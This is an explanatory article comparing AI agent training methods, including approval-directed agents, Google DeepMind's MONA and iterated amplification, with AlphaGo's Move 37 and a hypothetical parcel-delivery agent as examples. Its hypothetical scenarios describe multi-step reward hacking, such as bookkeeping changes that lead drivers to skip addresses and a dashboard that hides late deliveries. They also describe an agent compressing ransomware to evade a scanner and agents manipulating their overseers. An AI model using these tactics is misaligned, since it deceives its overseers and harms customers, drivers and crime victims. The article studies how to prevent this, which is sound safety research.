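# Superhuman novelty versus human-approvable strategies in AI system design

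## Four ways to train an AI agent, and what it means for people to approve its plans

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching records, writing code or placing orders, with little human direction between them. Its developers can train it to follow only plans that a person would endorse beforehand, or they can reward it for good results and let it work out how to achieve them. Training on results has produced strategies that surprised the best human experts and turned out to be sound. It has also produced behaviour that scored well but was nothing like what the designers intended. Requiring approval beforehand should reduce this unintended behaviour, but it may also prevent some of the sound strategies that experts would not have expected. Researchers disagree about the size of both effects.

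### One task, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a parcel firm asks an agent to cut its delivery costs. The agent can read order records, redraw van routes, change the time slots customers see and write to outside carriers. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, stored in the settings of a neural network. A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent has done. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and collects rewards, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. A *step* is one stretch of this activity. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, ends a step wherever a reward arrives or the surroundings respond in a way that could affect what the agent does next. The *overseer* is the person, group or system whose judgement supplies the training signal or the permission to act.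 At the parcel firm, this might be the operations manager, perhaps with the help of software.

*Imitation learning* would use ten years of dispatchers' decisions from the firm's archive to make the agent more likely to do what a dispatcher did in the same situation. The feedback measures only how closely the agent matches the dispatchers, so a route that would halve the fuel bill counts as an error if no dispatcher ever chose it.

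Under *process-based supervision*, a reviewer marks each piece of the work separately, such as whether the agent used the right week's orders, whether its forecast allows for the holidays, and whether the routes respect the legal limit on drivers' hours. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, argues for building AI systems this way, out of subtasks that people can understand and supervise directly. It compares this approach to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of earlier launches to go on, but they expected the telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts. Marking each step does not rule out long schemes, however. In some versions, training also credits an early step with later rewards, so the agent can learn to take that step for what it sets up.

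An *approval-directed agent* takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly. For example, the agent might propose moving 300 addresses from the northern depot to the eastern one. The manager rates the proposal before any van has moved, so her rating is a forecast. Ought sketches a business adviser that learns to copy actions that a supervisor judges good in advance, after AI tools have helped the supervisor examine them. MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, applies a similar idea within reinforcement learning by training each step on a reward that includes the overseer's estimate of that step's later usefulness. Approval differs from imitation because the manager can give top marks to a proposal that nobody at the firm would have come up with.

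In *outcome-based training*, the firm lets the agent act, calculates the cost per parcel at the end of the quarter and bases the reward on that figure. Nobody has to judge the plan. If the cost fell, training reinforces whatever the agent did, including anything nobody noticed or understood. The equivalent in Ought's business adviser example is a network trained on returns or other long-term measures to pick actions that look good in hindsight.

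Real systems often mix these methods. Ought's intermediate design has people choose actions in advance and uses predicted long-term figures only to decide between options that look about equally good. One of the most famous surprises in machine learning also came from a system that mixed methods.

### Move 37

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. It has around 10^170 possible positions, far too many for a computer to search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that could beat a professional.

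A network was first trained to imitate skilled human players, using 30 million positions from their games, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. The researchers then made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. No one graded individual moves, and the copy received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people. Hassabis (2016), the head of DeepMind, wrote in *AlphaGo* that the second stage was added because the goal was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them".

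The finished program used both kinds of training. The imitation network suggested moves, and Silver and colleagues found that it did this better than its stronger copy, presumably because people's choices are more varied. Another network, trained on games of self-play, estimated the chance of winning from each position. When AlphaGo searched ahead, each move got a bonus proportional to the probability the imitation network gave it. The bonus shrank each time the search returned to that move, so the estimated chance of winning counted for more. This design probably explains how a program that had learned from people could choose a move that people almost never play.

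It did so in Seoul in March 2016, in the second game of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally against one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit, but they normally make it closer to the edge. A viewer recalled in a comment on *What was so great about Move 37*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking someone had entered the move incorrectly. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reports that some observers suspected a glitch. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Google, DeepMind's owner, afterwards put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. In a statement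 reproduced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee said he had thought of the program as a machine for calculating probabilities, but the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The move's quality is less settled than its fame suggests. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. But the main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, reports in a reply to *What was so great about Move 37* that modern programs' estimate of who is ahead hardly changes over that move and the next few, and that both players had other options about as good. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of around 25% before any search. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), which published a KataGo analysis of the game, found that the program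 would have played one exchange elsewhere and then the same move. "Decisive" is probably too strong, since the developer's account rests on analysis by stronger programs, while Hassabis was writing for an anniversary. Still, nobody in this exchange thinks the move was bad, and the experts who watched it live could not tell that it was good.

Their confusion did no harm because, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The rules determine who has won, and the designers wanted only to win, so a strategy that earned more reward was better even if nobody could follow it. If a surprising move had turned out to be bad, DeepMind would have lost one game.

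The parcel firm has no such guarantee. Cost per parcel is a proxy for a much wider set of goals, including keeping customers, obeying the law and not wearing out the drivers. If the agent does something baffling and the cost falls, it may have found something that generations of dispatchers missed, or it may have reached a situation where cost per parcel no longer tracks what the firm cares about. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people cannot be relied on to notice this ambiguity or to work out which explanation is true.

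The bad explanation is *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. This can happen with human ratings as well as cost figures. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings can start telling users what they want to hear, because users rate agreement highly. That takes only one step, whereas *multi-step* reward hacking needs at least two steps together, neither of which would be enough alone. The parcel agent might first suggest that the firm stop counting the cost of a second delivery attempt when the customer was out, which sounds like sensible bookkeeping. Some weeks later it might draw up schedules so tight that drivers skip awkward addresses and record the customer as absent. A manager who looked at either decision alone could easily approve it.

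### Five cases of human evaluation

Whether a person can approve a plan is not a yes-or-no matter. At the parcel firm at least five situations could arise.

- A person would have thought of the plan. The agent merges two half-empty rounds on Tuesdays, and any dispatcher with a free afternoon would have done the same.
- A person would not have thought of it but endorses it on sight. The agent proposes loading the vans the evening before, so that they clear the ring road ahead of the traffic, and the manager sees the point at once.
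- A person endorses it after an explanation, or with help from AI. The new map of delivery rounds looks like a spilled jigsaw, but a second system checks it against past orders and points out the bottleneck that it removes, and after an hour the manager is satisfied.
- A person can check only the result. Every morning the agent reroutes the whole fleet by a rule that nobody can follow. The manager could not have said in advance that it would work, but the parcels arrive, the fuel bills fall and the drivers get home on time.
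- A person cannot reliably check even the result. The agent renegotiates dozens of contracts with carriers and reorganises the accounts through which the firm measures its costs. Reported costs go down. Whether the saving is real, or will return in three years as lost customers and bankrupt carriers, no one can establish, partly because the evidence now passes through systems that the agent has changed.

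An *approvable strategy* is a plan that the overseer would endorse before anyone carries it out, if necessary after an explanation or with assistance. An agent restricted to approvable strategies can therefore use any plan that people would have devised themselves, would accept on sight, or could come to accept with help. The dispute is about plans that people can judge only by their results, and plans that they cannot reliably judge even by their results.

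Where people can check the result, outcome-based training has a sound signal, and the worry is mainly how much harm a failed trial would do. Losing a game of Go does no harm, but a failed overhaul of a delivery network could bankrupt the firm. Where people cannot check the result, a good plan and a plan that merely looks good can earn the same reward, and further training does not separate them.

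The same plan can also fall under different headings for different people. The commentators in Seoul needed to see the rest of the game before they could tell that Move 37 was good. Fan Hui, a European champion who had spent months playing against AlphaGo and advising its developers, was puzzled for about ten seconds and then saw how the stone worked with the others on the board. Whether people can judge a plan therefore depends on who they are and what experience and tools they have.

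### Why "novel" does not mean "not approvable"

The Go record shows that people can approve a plan that no person would have invented. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan Hui, 2017) describes several of the program's departures from accepted theory, including an early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point. Textbooks had long advised against this invasion in the opening because the usual sequence secures the corner but gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual follow-up moves, so the corner was slightly less secure but the opponent gained much less outside it. A competent player can follow that reasoning in a minute, though generations of professionals had not acted on it. Within about a year of the Seoul match, at least one professional had tried the invasion in an official game.

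Rarity is also a poor guide to whether a move is beyond human players. In the fourth game, Lee played a startling move of his own, the 78th, and won. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Move 37.

However, people sometimes adopt novel strategies without understanding them. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professionals were copying AlphaGo's unfamiliar openings in tournaments even though no one fully understood how some of them led to victory, and that the copies had not yet brought consistent wins. Those players were trusting AlphaGo's results. The KataGo developer doubts that anyone could usefully justify Move 37 in words, since it rests on a feel for which positions will turn out well 50 or 100 moves later. The developer thinks professionals who find such moves natural today have mostly absorbed that feel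 from practice with strong programs. This suggests that people could learn to approve strategies without an explanation, but doing so depends on thousands of games with a clear winner, and few areas of business or policy offer anything like that.

### The question and three answers

If some valuable plans lie beyond what overseers can approve, requiring prior approval means giving up the benefits of those plans. The *competitiveness cost* of a safer design, also known as the alignment tax, is the performance, money or time that its users lose by not choosing the strongest design available. This cost is hard to measure because reported results can overstate a design's real performance. Suppose the parcel firm's approval-directed agent cuts reported costs by 6% and an outcome-trained rival cuts them by 10%. The competitiveness cost appears to be four percentage points. But if three of the rival's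 ten points come from skipped addresses and misleading bookkeeping, the real difference is one point, and the firm would need a check other than the reward itself to find that out.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a frontier that trades off an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" against the strength of the evidence that its actions do good. Designers have to pick a point on this frontier. They could train agents to follow only plans that an overseer would endorse in advance, or to find whatever plan scores best, including plans that no person can judge beforehand.

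Some researchers would limit powerful agents to plans that people approve, even if this means giving up some useful ones, because a strategy that nobody understands could do serious harm before anyone noticed. Others expect this loss to be small, since people with good explanations and AI assistance may be able to approve nearly every plan worth carrying out. A third group thinks the largest benefits of advanced AI will come from plans that people cannot judge in advance, so requiring approval first would defeat much of the purpose of building such systems.

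## The view that agents should be kept to plans their overseers endorse

People who hold this view worry that a designer will give a capable agent a goal that is slightly wrong. The agent would then pursue the wrong thing with all its ability, and it might achieve more of it if nobody discovered the mistake. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested not giving the agent a goal. His essay *Approval directed agents*, available on the reference site Arbital, describes an agent that takes the action it expects its overseer would rate most highly if the overseer considered it at length.

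Hugh would rarely have to rate anything, because the agent works from a prediction of his answer. He can therefore oversee many agents at once, and each agent can predict what he would say with far more time and help than a real decision would justify. He could also judge choices in much finer detail. With a chess program, he might rate each decision about which line of play to examine next, instead of the move the program plays. A program that made billions of these small decisions, each as well as Hugh could after long thought, might play much better than Hugh.

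The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and its overseer, Hugh. Christiano accepts that this limits the quality of the agent's decisions to the ability of whichever is less capable. If Hugh oversees a chess program move by move, it plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, whether or not they are. Christiano would raise this limit gradually, starting with simple agents under simple overseers. Each agent could then advise Hugh or oversee a more capable successor.

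Hugh's choice of ratings also affects which risks the agent takes. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes Hugh knows whether it is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to every other action, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh should instead reward the action that was best given what the agent knew, and make his ratings reflect the stakes. If driving onto an unsafe bridge earned −1,000, the expected rating for crossing would fall to about −9, and the agent would look for another route.

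### Why judging actions should be easier than judging outcomes

Christiano has Hugh rate actions rather than outcomes, even though outcomes are what people ultimately care about. Rating outcomes would take an extremely intelligent overseer, one able in principle to evaluate the whole future of the universe. *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up essay, develops the point. A possible future may span billions of years and contain worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers, and a person might have to settle every open question about what is worth valuing before they could judge it well. The overseer needs to know only what the agent knows to judge an action well enough to guide the agent.

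Christiano illustrates this with an agent that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence and thinking time. If he thinks for at least as long as the agent and uses at least as much evidence, an agent that predicts his opinion will choose as well as one that predicts the diamond's location.

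To rate outcomes, the manager of the parcel firm would have to say what the firm, its drivers and its customers' lives should look like in ten years. To rate the transfer of 300 addresses to the eastern depot, she needs only the order records, the maps and the agent's forecast. The second task is much easier, but it gets harder as the agent becomes more capable. If the agent has found patterns in ten years of orders that nobody can put into words, she no longer has all the information its plan is based on. Christiano considers it a key open question whether AI assistants could close this gap in her knowledge. His argument is strongest where the gap is small.

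He also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals superficially, the agent will behave half-heartedly, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has approved actions that hide the problem. If the agent is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence is wasted. Shutting the agent down should also be easier. An agent with a goal might calculate that continuing to run would serve its users better, whereas an approval-directed agent switches itself off if its user would rate that more highly.

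### Present judgement and later ratings

An agent that tries to maximise approval over time has a reason to change the person who gives it. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares this with the older problem of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the source of its own reward. If an agent aims to get a high score from a program, its best plan may be to rewrite the program. Designers can prevent this by having the current program score each plan before the agent acts. A plan to rewrite the program then scores badly, because it achieves nothing that the current program counts. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. In the hard problem, the score depends on a human's judgement, and the agent can manipulate the human. Approval-directed agents deal with this similarly, by choosing each action for the approval the human would give it instead of planning to maximise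 approval overall.

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, restates the comparison using brainwashing. An overseer would rate a plan to brainwash him very low now, but highly once it had been carried out. At the parcel firm, the agent might redesign the manager's dashboard so that late deliveries no longer appear. She would be delighted with the figures by the end of the year, but she would reject a plan to hide late deliveries from her if asked today.

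Byrnes compares such an agent to a man who takes pride in his honesty and admires someone who prizes honesty. The man would love that person's praise, but he would not fake honesty to get it, because when he considers doing so, he imagines the person being appalled. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way, though he rejects the methods Christiano proposed for building such agents and has no finished method of his own.

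Demski and Byrnes both identify two problems with this view. First, no one could inspect the billions of plans an agent might consider, so a learned model of the overseer would have to evaluate them, and its output will sometimes differ from the real overseer's judgment. Second, the agent seems limited to ideas the overseer can evaluate. Byrnes imagines an AI working on nanotechnology that considers a line of research whose name its overseer doesn't understand.

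### How MONA trains an agent

Christiano described how an agent should choose its actions, and a paper by Farquhar and colleagues turned a version of the idea into a training method. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, says in replies to a post by the group that he probably got the idea from Christiano. The paper was meant to state the idea more rigorously, identify where the safety comes from, and test it.

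Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. AlphaGo showed that reinforcement learning can take an agent outside that area. Scalable oversight is meant to widen it by helping people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone, while MONA is meant to remove the agent's incentive to leave it. David Lindner, one of Farquhar's co-authors, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025) that the aim is to prevent bad behaviour even when people do not notice it.

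Detecting and penalising bad behaviour may not be enough, because training against a detector can teach an agent to evade it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to make money by sending out ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. A scanner that checks outgoing code catches the attack. If the designers then use ordinary reinforcement learning to penalise whatever the scanner catches, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA should not learn to do this, because compressing the code does not look useful to the overseer, even if she has never thought about how to fool a scanner.

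To use MONA, designers divide the work into steps that an overseer can judge. Lindner suggests letting an agent work on a research task for perhaps an hour before asking whether its approach is good, rather than waiting a day to evaluate it. The overseer scores each step on what it achieved immediately and how much she expects it to help later. Training then uses only that score to make the agent's behaviour in that step more or less likely. Even if a task runs to hundreds of steps, later scores never change how training treats an earlier one.

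The difference from ordinary training is easiest to see in the quantity that each method maximises. Let *i* be the present step and *n* the last. The *state* sᵢ is the situation the agent faces, aᵢ is the action its policy chooses there, and r(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γⁿ⁻ⁱ r(sₙ, aₙ)]

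E is the expected value, the average over the ways the task might continue if the agent keeps following its policy. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If it is 1, they count in full.

*Myopic*, or one-step, optimisation keeps only the reward for the present action:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

This is the same as setting γ to 0. Training no longer gives the agent any reason to prepare for later steps, whether for a reward hack or for something useful. If the parcel agent's only reward came from completed deliveries, it would earn nothing for planning tomorrow's routes.

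MONA adds the overseer's foresight:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, for what the action achieves immediately, and rᴬ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Both are rewards for the current step.

Consider the parcel agent's scheme to stop counting second delivery attempts and later profit from skipped addresses. Suppose the first move, the bookkeeping change, earns nothing immediately but allows a later reward of 10. The agent could instead first correct errors in the address database, which also earns nothing immediately but leads to a later reward of 6. The manager gives the bookkeeping change an approval of 1 and the corrections an approval of 4. With no discounting, the three methods value the two moves as follows.

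| First move | Ordinary training | One-step training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop counting second attempts | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Correct the address database | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

Ordinary training favours the scheme, MONA favours the corrections, and one-step training favours neither. MONA favours the corrections because the manager thinks accurate addresses will be more useful than a change in the bookkeeping, not because she has detected the scheme. Lindner told Filan that he expects this to be typical, because the opening moves of a reward hack tend to look odd or pointless to someone who does not know their purpose. However, if the manager had given the bookkeeping change a 5, MONA would have reinforced it.

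### Foresight from the reward and foresight from optimisation

In their post, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways training can make an agent take account of the future. In "foresight-via-optimization", the training procedure credits an action with the later rewards it made possible. Reinforcement learning normally gets most of its power this way, because it can find long sequences of actions that no one thought of. In "foresight-via-reward", a person thinks ahead and gives more reward to actions that seem likely to be useful. In its basic form, MONA uses only foresight-via-reward, so it encourages only long-term plans whose steps made sense to the overseer.

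As Shah points out, the same is not true of process-based supervision when training passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

An agent trained with MONA can still surpass people, for example by working faster and at a larger scale than they can. It can also still cheat within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they think a single step is easier to evaluate and less dangerous. It gives the agent fewer opportunities to tamper with the evaluation, and designers can keep steps small enough to limit the harm each can do. Over many steps, an agent can reach situations unlike any people have experienced. Lindner thinks people in such situations are likely to trust the measured reward more and their own understanding less.

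### Why approval must come before the results

Farquhar and colleagues insist that approval should depend on how good an action seems, without checking what happens after the agent takes it. Suppose the parcel manager waited to rate the bookkeeping change until she had seen the quarter's figures. The figures would be excellent, so she would rate the change highly. The score for the first step would then reflect the later reward, and training would again favour the scheme. For the same reason, designers cannot use automatic methods that score each step by working backwards from the final result.

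The overseer can use almost any other source of foresight. She can ask the agent to explain its proposal, consult another AI system, run a forecasting exercise or have researchers spend thousands of hours studying the likely consequences. However, an explanation gives the agent another way to win undeserved approval within the step. Christiano included hindsight among the resources that Hugh might hypothetically use, but MONA rules out hindsight that comes from observing the actual effects of the agent's action.

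Shah would relax the rule slightly for an agent that operates a computer. He would let the overseer see the immediate effect of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seems safe and should prevent many silly errors. Even without this change, he expects most mistakes to be minor. If an inattentive overseer approves of clicking on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, she can approve of going back at the next step. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but could still book the table.

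Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about the agent's incentives, using a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how decisions, events and rewards affect one another. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. This is the case when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the decision's score.

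In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the present state and, through it, every later state until the task ends. Every reward along the way counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all present and later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the present step's instantaneous reward and approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the present state, but nothing later.

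The theorem holds only if the approval does not depend on results. If the manager waited for the quarter's figures, there would be an arrow from later states to her rating, and the agent would again have an incentive to control those states. Even when she does not wait, the agent has an incentive to influence her opinion of the present step, for example by making a proposal sound better than it is. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so it does not rule out long-term plans that a trained agent acquired in some other way.

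### Six ways to construct approval

MONA does not specify how the overseer should form her estimate. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The first methods base approval on what the overseer can foresee, and later ones rely increasingly on what the agent achieves.

In the most restrictive method, the overseer imagines finishing the task herself. The parcel manager would consider whether moving the 300 addresses would help her cut costs if she took over from there, and would approve the move only if it would. She might never have thought of the move herself, but she has to be able to see how she would use it.

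In a looser method, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does afterwards. She can then approve a new map of delivery rounds that only the agent could manage day to day, provided she sees why it should help. Farquhar and colleagues think this will often be the right choice, because evaluating a plan is easier than producing and carrying it out. They used a similar form of approval in their main language-model experiments.

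She could also delegate the prediction to a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The agent could then learn plans that she does not understand, as long as the predictor does. But a predictor can foresee a good result without revealing that it comes about in a bad way. If the firm ran a market on next quarter's cost per parcel, traders might realise that the new schedules would lead drivers to skip addresses, and bet that costs would fall. The manager would see the encouraging price but not the reason for it. In a reply to the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah agrees that with a prediction market it is no longer accurate to say that individual people understand the strategy.

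The remaining methods base approval on the results of carrying out the task. The overseer might complete the task herself, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and base her approval on the reward she achieves. She can then approve actions whose benefits she did not foresee but could bring about. However, she may also approve reward hacks that she could complete without realising it, and the agent has a reason to nudge her towards them. When Farquhar and colleagues used a frozen AI model to complete the task in this way, reward hacking returned.

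If the agent completes the task in a simulator instead, it can learn almost any strategy that works there. This rules out only reward hacks that exploit features of the real world missing from the simulator. Finally, the overseer could let the agent finish the task in the real world and calculate approval from the rewards it collects. This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning, which allows the same novel strategies but removes MONA's protection.

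Farquhar and colleagues left others to find out which method strikes the best balance. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) makes a small start by testing learned overseers, which produced no observed reward hacking but much lower task success than ideal approval.

The choice of overseer matters as well as the method. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained with MONA would have difficulty learning Move 37, and perhaps could not learn it at all, because the foresight behind it surprised people. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure when he interviewed Lindner. He thought a strong amateur's estimate of the position would not have favoured the move, but a top professional's in 2016 might have. Lindner replied that a team of experts could also have debated the move, and agreed that an agent might plausibly have learned it that way. Filan proposed training a Go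 program on an amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

### Adjusting the horizon

Designers do not have to choose between one-step training and rewards that reach back from the end of the task. They can let optimisation look a fixed number of steps ahead and leave the rest to the overseer. If that number is *m*, the agent maximises

E[rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ rᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵐ rᴵ(sᵢ₊ₘ, aᵢ₊ₘ) + rᴬ(sᵢ₊ₘ₊₁, aᵢ₊ₘ₊₁)]

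The agent's objective counts instantaneous rewards up to *m* steps ahead and uses the overseer's approval in place of everything after that. When *m* is small, most of the foresight comes from the overseer. As *m* approaches the length of the task, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Lowering the discount factor would also shorten the agent's horizon, but it would reduce the weight of later rewards gradually. With a cutoff at *m* steps, nearby rewards can keep most of their weight while those beyond the horizon are excluded.

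A horizon longer than one step does not fully remove the influence of rewards beyond it. Rewards just past the horizon still shape how the agent behaves in later steps, and that behaviour affects the return from the present step. Farquhar and colleagues think this effect is hard to predict but probably less dangerous than optimising for the distant rewards directly.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more scope for multi-step reward hacking, but there are exceptions. Suppose an agent must choose between an upper path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a lower path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, where the third step gives it −100. An agent that looks three steps ahead compares 91 with −91 and takes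 the upper path. Farquhar and colleagues use a case like this to show that they cannot prove a general rule about longer horizons without strong assumptions about the tasks an agent will face.

Choosing the size of a step raises much the same problem, since one long step can contain as much planning as several short ones. In his interview with Filan, Lindner advises using the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. Better tools for the overseer might allow longer steps. The safe length could be short for a very capable agent, and nobody knows how short it would have to be.

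### The trade

Google DeepMind (2025) says MONA is meant to keep any long-term planning by AI systems understandable to people. Lindner does not think this would limit agents to human-level performance. When he reads students' research proposals, he often recognises excellent ideas that he would not have had himself, so he expects that feedback from people like him could train an agent to do research much better than he does. He does not claim that such an agent would match the best one that outcome-based training could produce if the reward were well specified or the designers were lucky.

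Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained with their method should not learn harmful strategies that people cannot understand, but they acknowledge that it will also miss "incomprehensible plans that happen to be really good". They think this tradeoff is probably worthwhile for sufficiently superhuman AI systems.

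## The view that human-endorsed methods can keep pace

An overseer who never improves will eventually hold a capable agent back. Christiano proposed that each agent help the overseer judge the next one. She could then approve a wider range of plans as the agents became more capable, and requiring her approval might hold them back very little.

In an essay on Arbital, Christiano wrote that the human evaluating an agent only needs to be close enough to it in intelligence to follow it. He thinks it would be fine if she took a few days to evaluate a decision that the agent could make in a few seconds. She can use other agents and any other technology she has, or delegate the judgement to people she trusts. Christiano thought this arrangement had to last at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as when he wrote, and he saw little point in planning further ahead.

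### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) developed a training method along these lines for tasks that no one can judge directly and whose results take too long to learn from. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a public transport system. Developers could train an AI system to copy planners' judgements, but those may be far from the best possible. They could also train it on how real transport systems turned out, but each new result would take ten years to arrive.

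In iterated amplification, a person works with several copies of the current agent. She takes a question, breaks it into smaller questions, gives each to a copy, and decides on an answer once she has seen the replies. Training then teaches the agent to give that answer directly, without the team. The improved agent replaces the copies in the team, and the cycle starts again. If H is the person and Xₙ is the agent after *n* rounds, then

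Xₙ₊₁ learns to predict the answers of Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ)

where Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ) stands for the person working with copies of Xₙ. In practice, training runs continuously, without separate rounds.

The agent begins by answering at random, so the person is effectively working alone. It learns to copy the simple answers she can give without help. She can then use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the agent learns to answer in turn. She never has to solve a hard problem by herself, but she must know which smaller questions would help and how to use the answers. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate her part and generates the agent's training data.

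For the transport system, she might ask which design would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. One copy of the agent could break the first question down into which groups of passengers each design would serve badly and how many people it could carry through the bottlenecks. Another could look up what comparable projects cost to build and maintain. She would still have to decide how much it is worth spending to avoid leaving a district without a station. Christiano and colleagues hope the agent would learn these value judgements from her while it learned to plan.

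### A small example

The researchers tested the method on five puzzles with known answers, one of which clearly shows how ability builds up. It can be pictured as 64 numbered boxes, each containing a slip of paper with the number of a box on it, with no two slips the same. The agent is given a starting box and has to say which box someone would reach by following the slips 13 times.

The coordinator, who plays the person's part, can open boxes and knows one rule. To make an even number of jumps, make half of them, then make the same number again from wherever you land. If the number is odd, add one jump at the end. The question therefore breaks down like this:

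- 13 jumps are 6 jumps, 6 more, and 1.
- 6 jumps are 3 jumps and 3 more.
- 3 jumps are 3 single jumps, which the coordinator can make by opening boxes.

The coordinator can make two or three jumps without help, and the agent learns to answer those questions directly. The coordinator can then answer questions about four to seven jumps by asking the agent twice and opening one more box if the number is odd, and the agent learns to answer these too. The next three rounds raise the limit to 15, 31 and 63 jumps. After *n* rounds the agent can handle up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 jumps, although the coordinator's share of the work has hardly changed. This is why Christiano and colleagues say that, if all goes well, the agent approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

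The agent learned all five puzzles nearly as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. The other model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to break a question down, depending on the puzzle.

However, a hand-written program took the person's place, and the researchers had chosen puzzles that they knew how to break down. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of protecting a computer network. A person might divide the task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two could interact, and keep dividing until someone only has to say whether one line in a log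 file looks suspicious. A clever attack might leave no suspicious line, and then the person would need to have thought of the right question at an earlier stage of dividing the task.

Christiano and colleagues are optimistic mainly because dividing a task among copies of an agent doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the agent still has something to learn from the team. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard for people to work on in parallel. They also have no careers or office politics to distract them. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these problems.

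The finished agent does not have to follow the breakdown used in training. It may consider a problem as a whole and reach its answer in a completely different way, which can be much faster. But this weakens the claim that people have endorsed its methods, because the person approved how the team reached its answers and the agent learned only to match those answers.

### How an approvable agent could be superhuman

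A person may be able to approve every part of a piece of work that she couldn't do all by herself. Suppose a good dispatcher at the parcel firm could improve any van's route if she spent a day on it. The firm has 400 vans and the orders change every night, so she never has time. With 400 fast copies of an agent that plans as she does, the firm could give every route that much thought before morning. The manager could pick any van and follow the reasoning behind its route, but no group of dispatchers could have produced the whole schedule in time.

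In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) expects AI's speed and low cost to matter a great deal. He thinks these advantages will probably let AI systems transform the world well before they need a superhuman understanding of most of it, when they might still be worse than people in many important ways. He expects early systems to carry out impressive technological projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining these skills in large collaborations. Many people would take part at first, and AI would do more of the work over time.

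An approvable agent could also produce ideas that no person has had, like AlphaGo's early corner invasion, as long as people could come to understand why the ideas worked. Christiano thinks that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. If he is right, people could approve many of an agent's discoveries.

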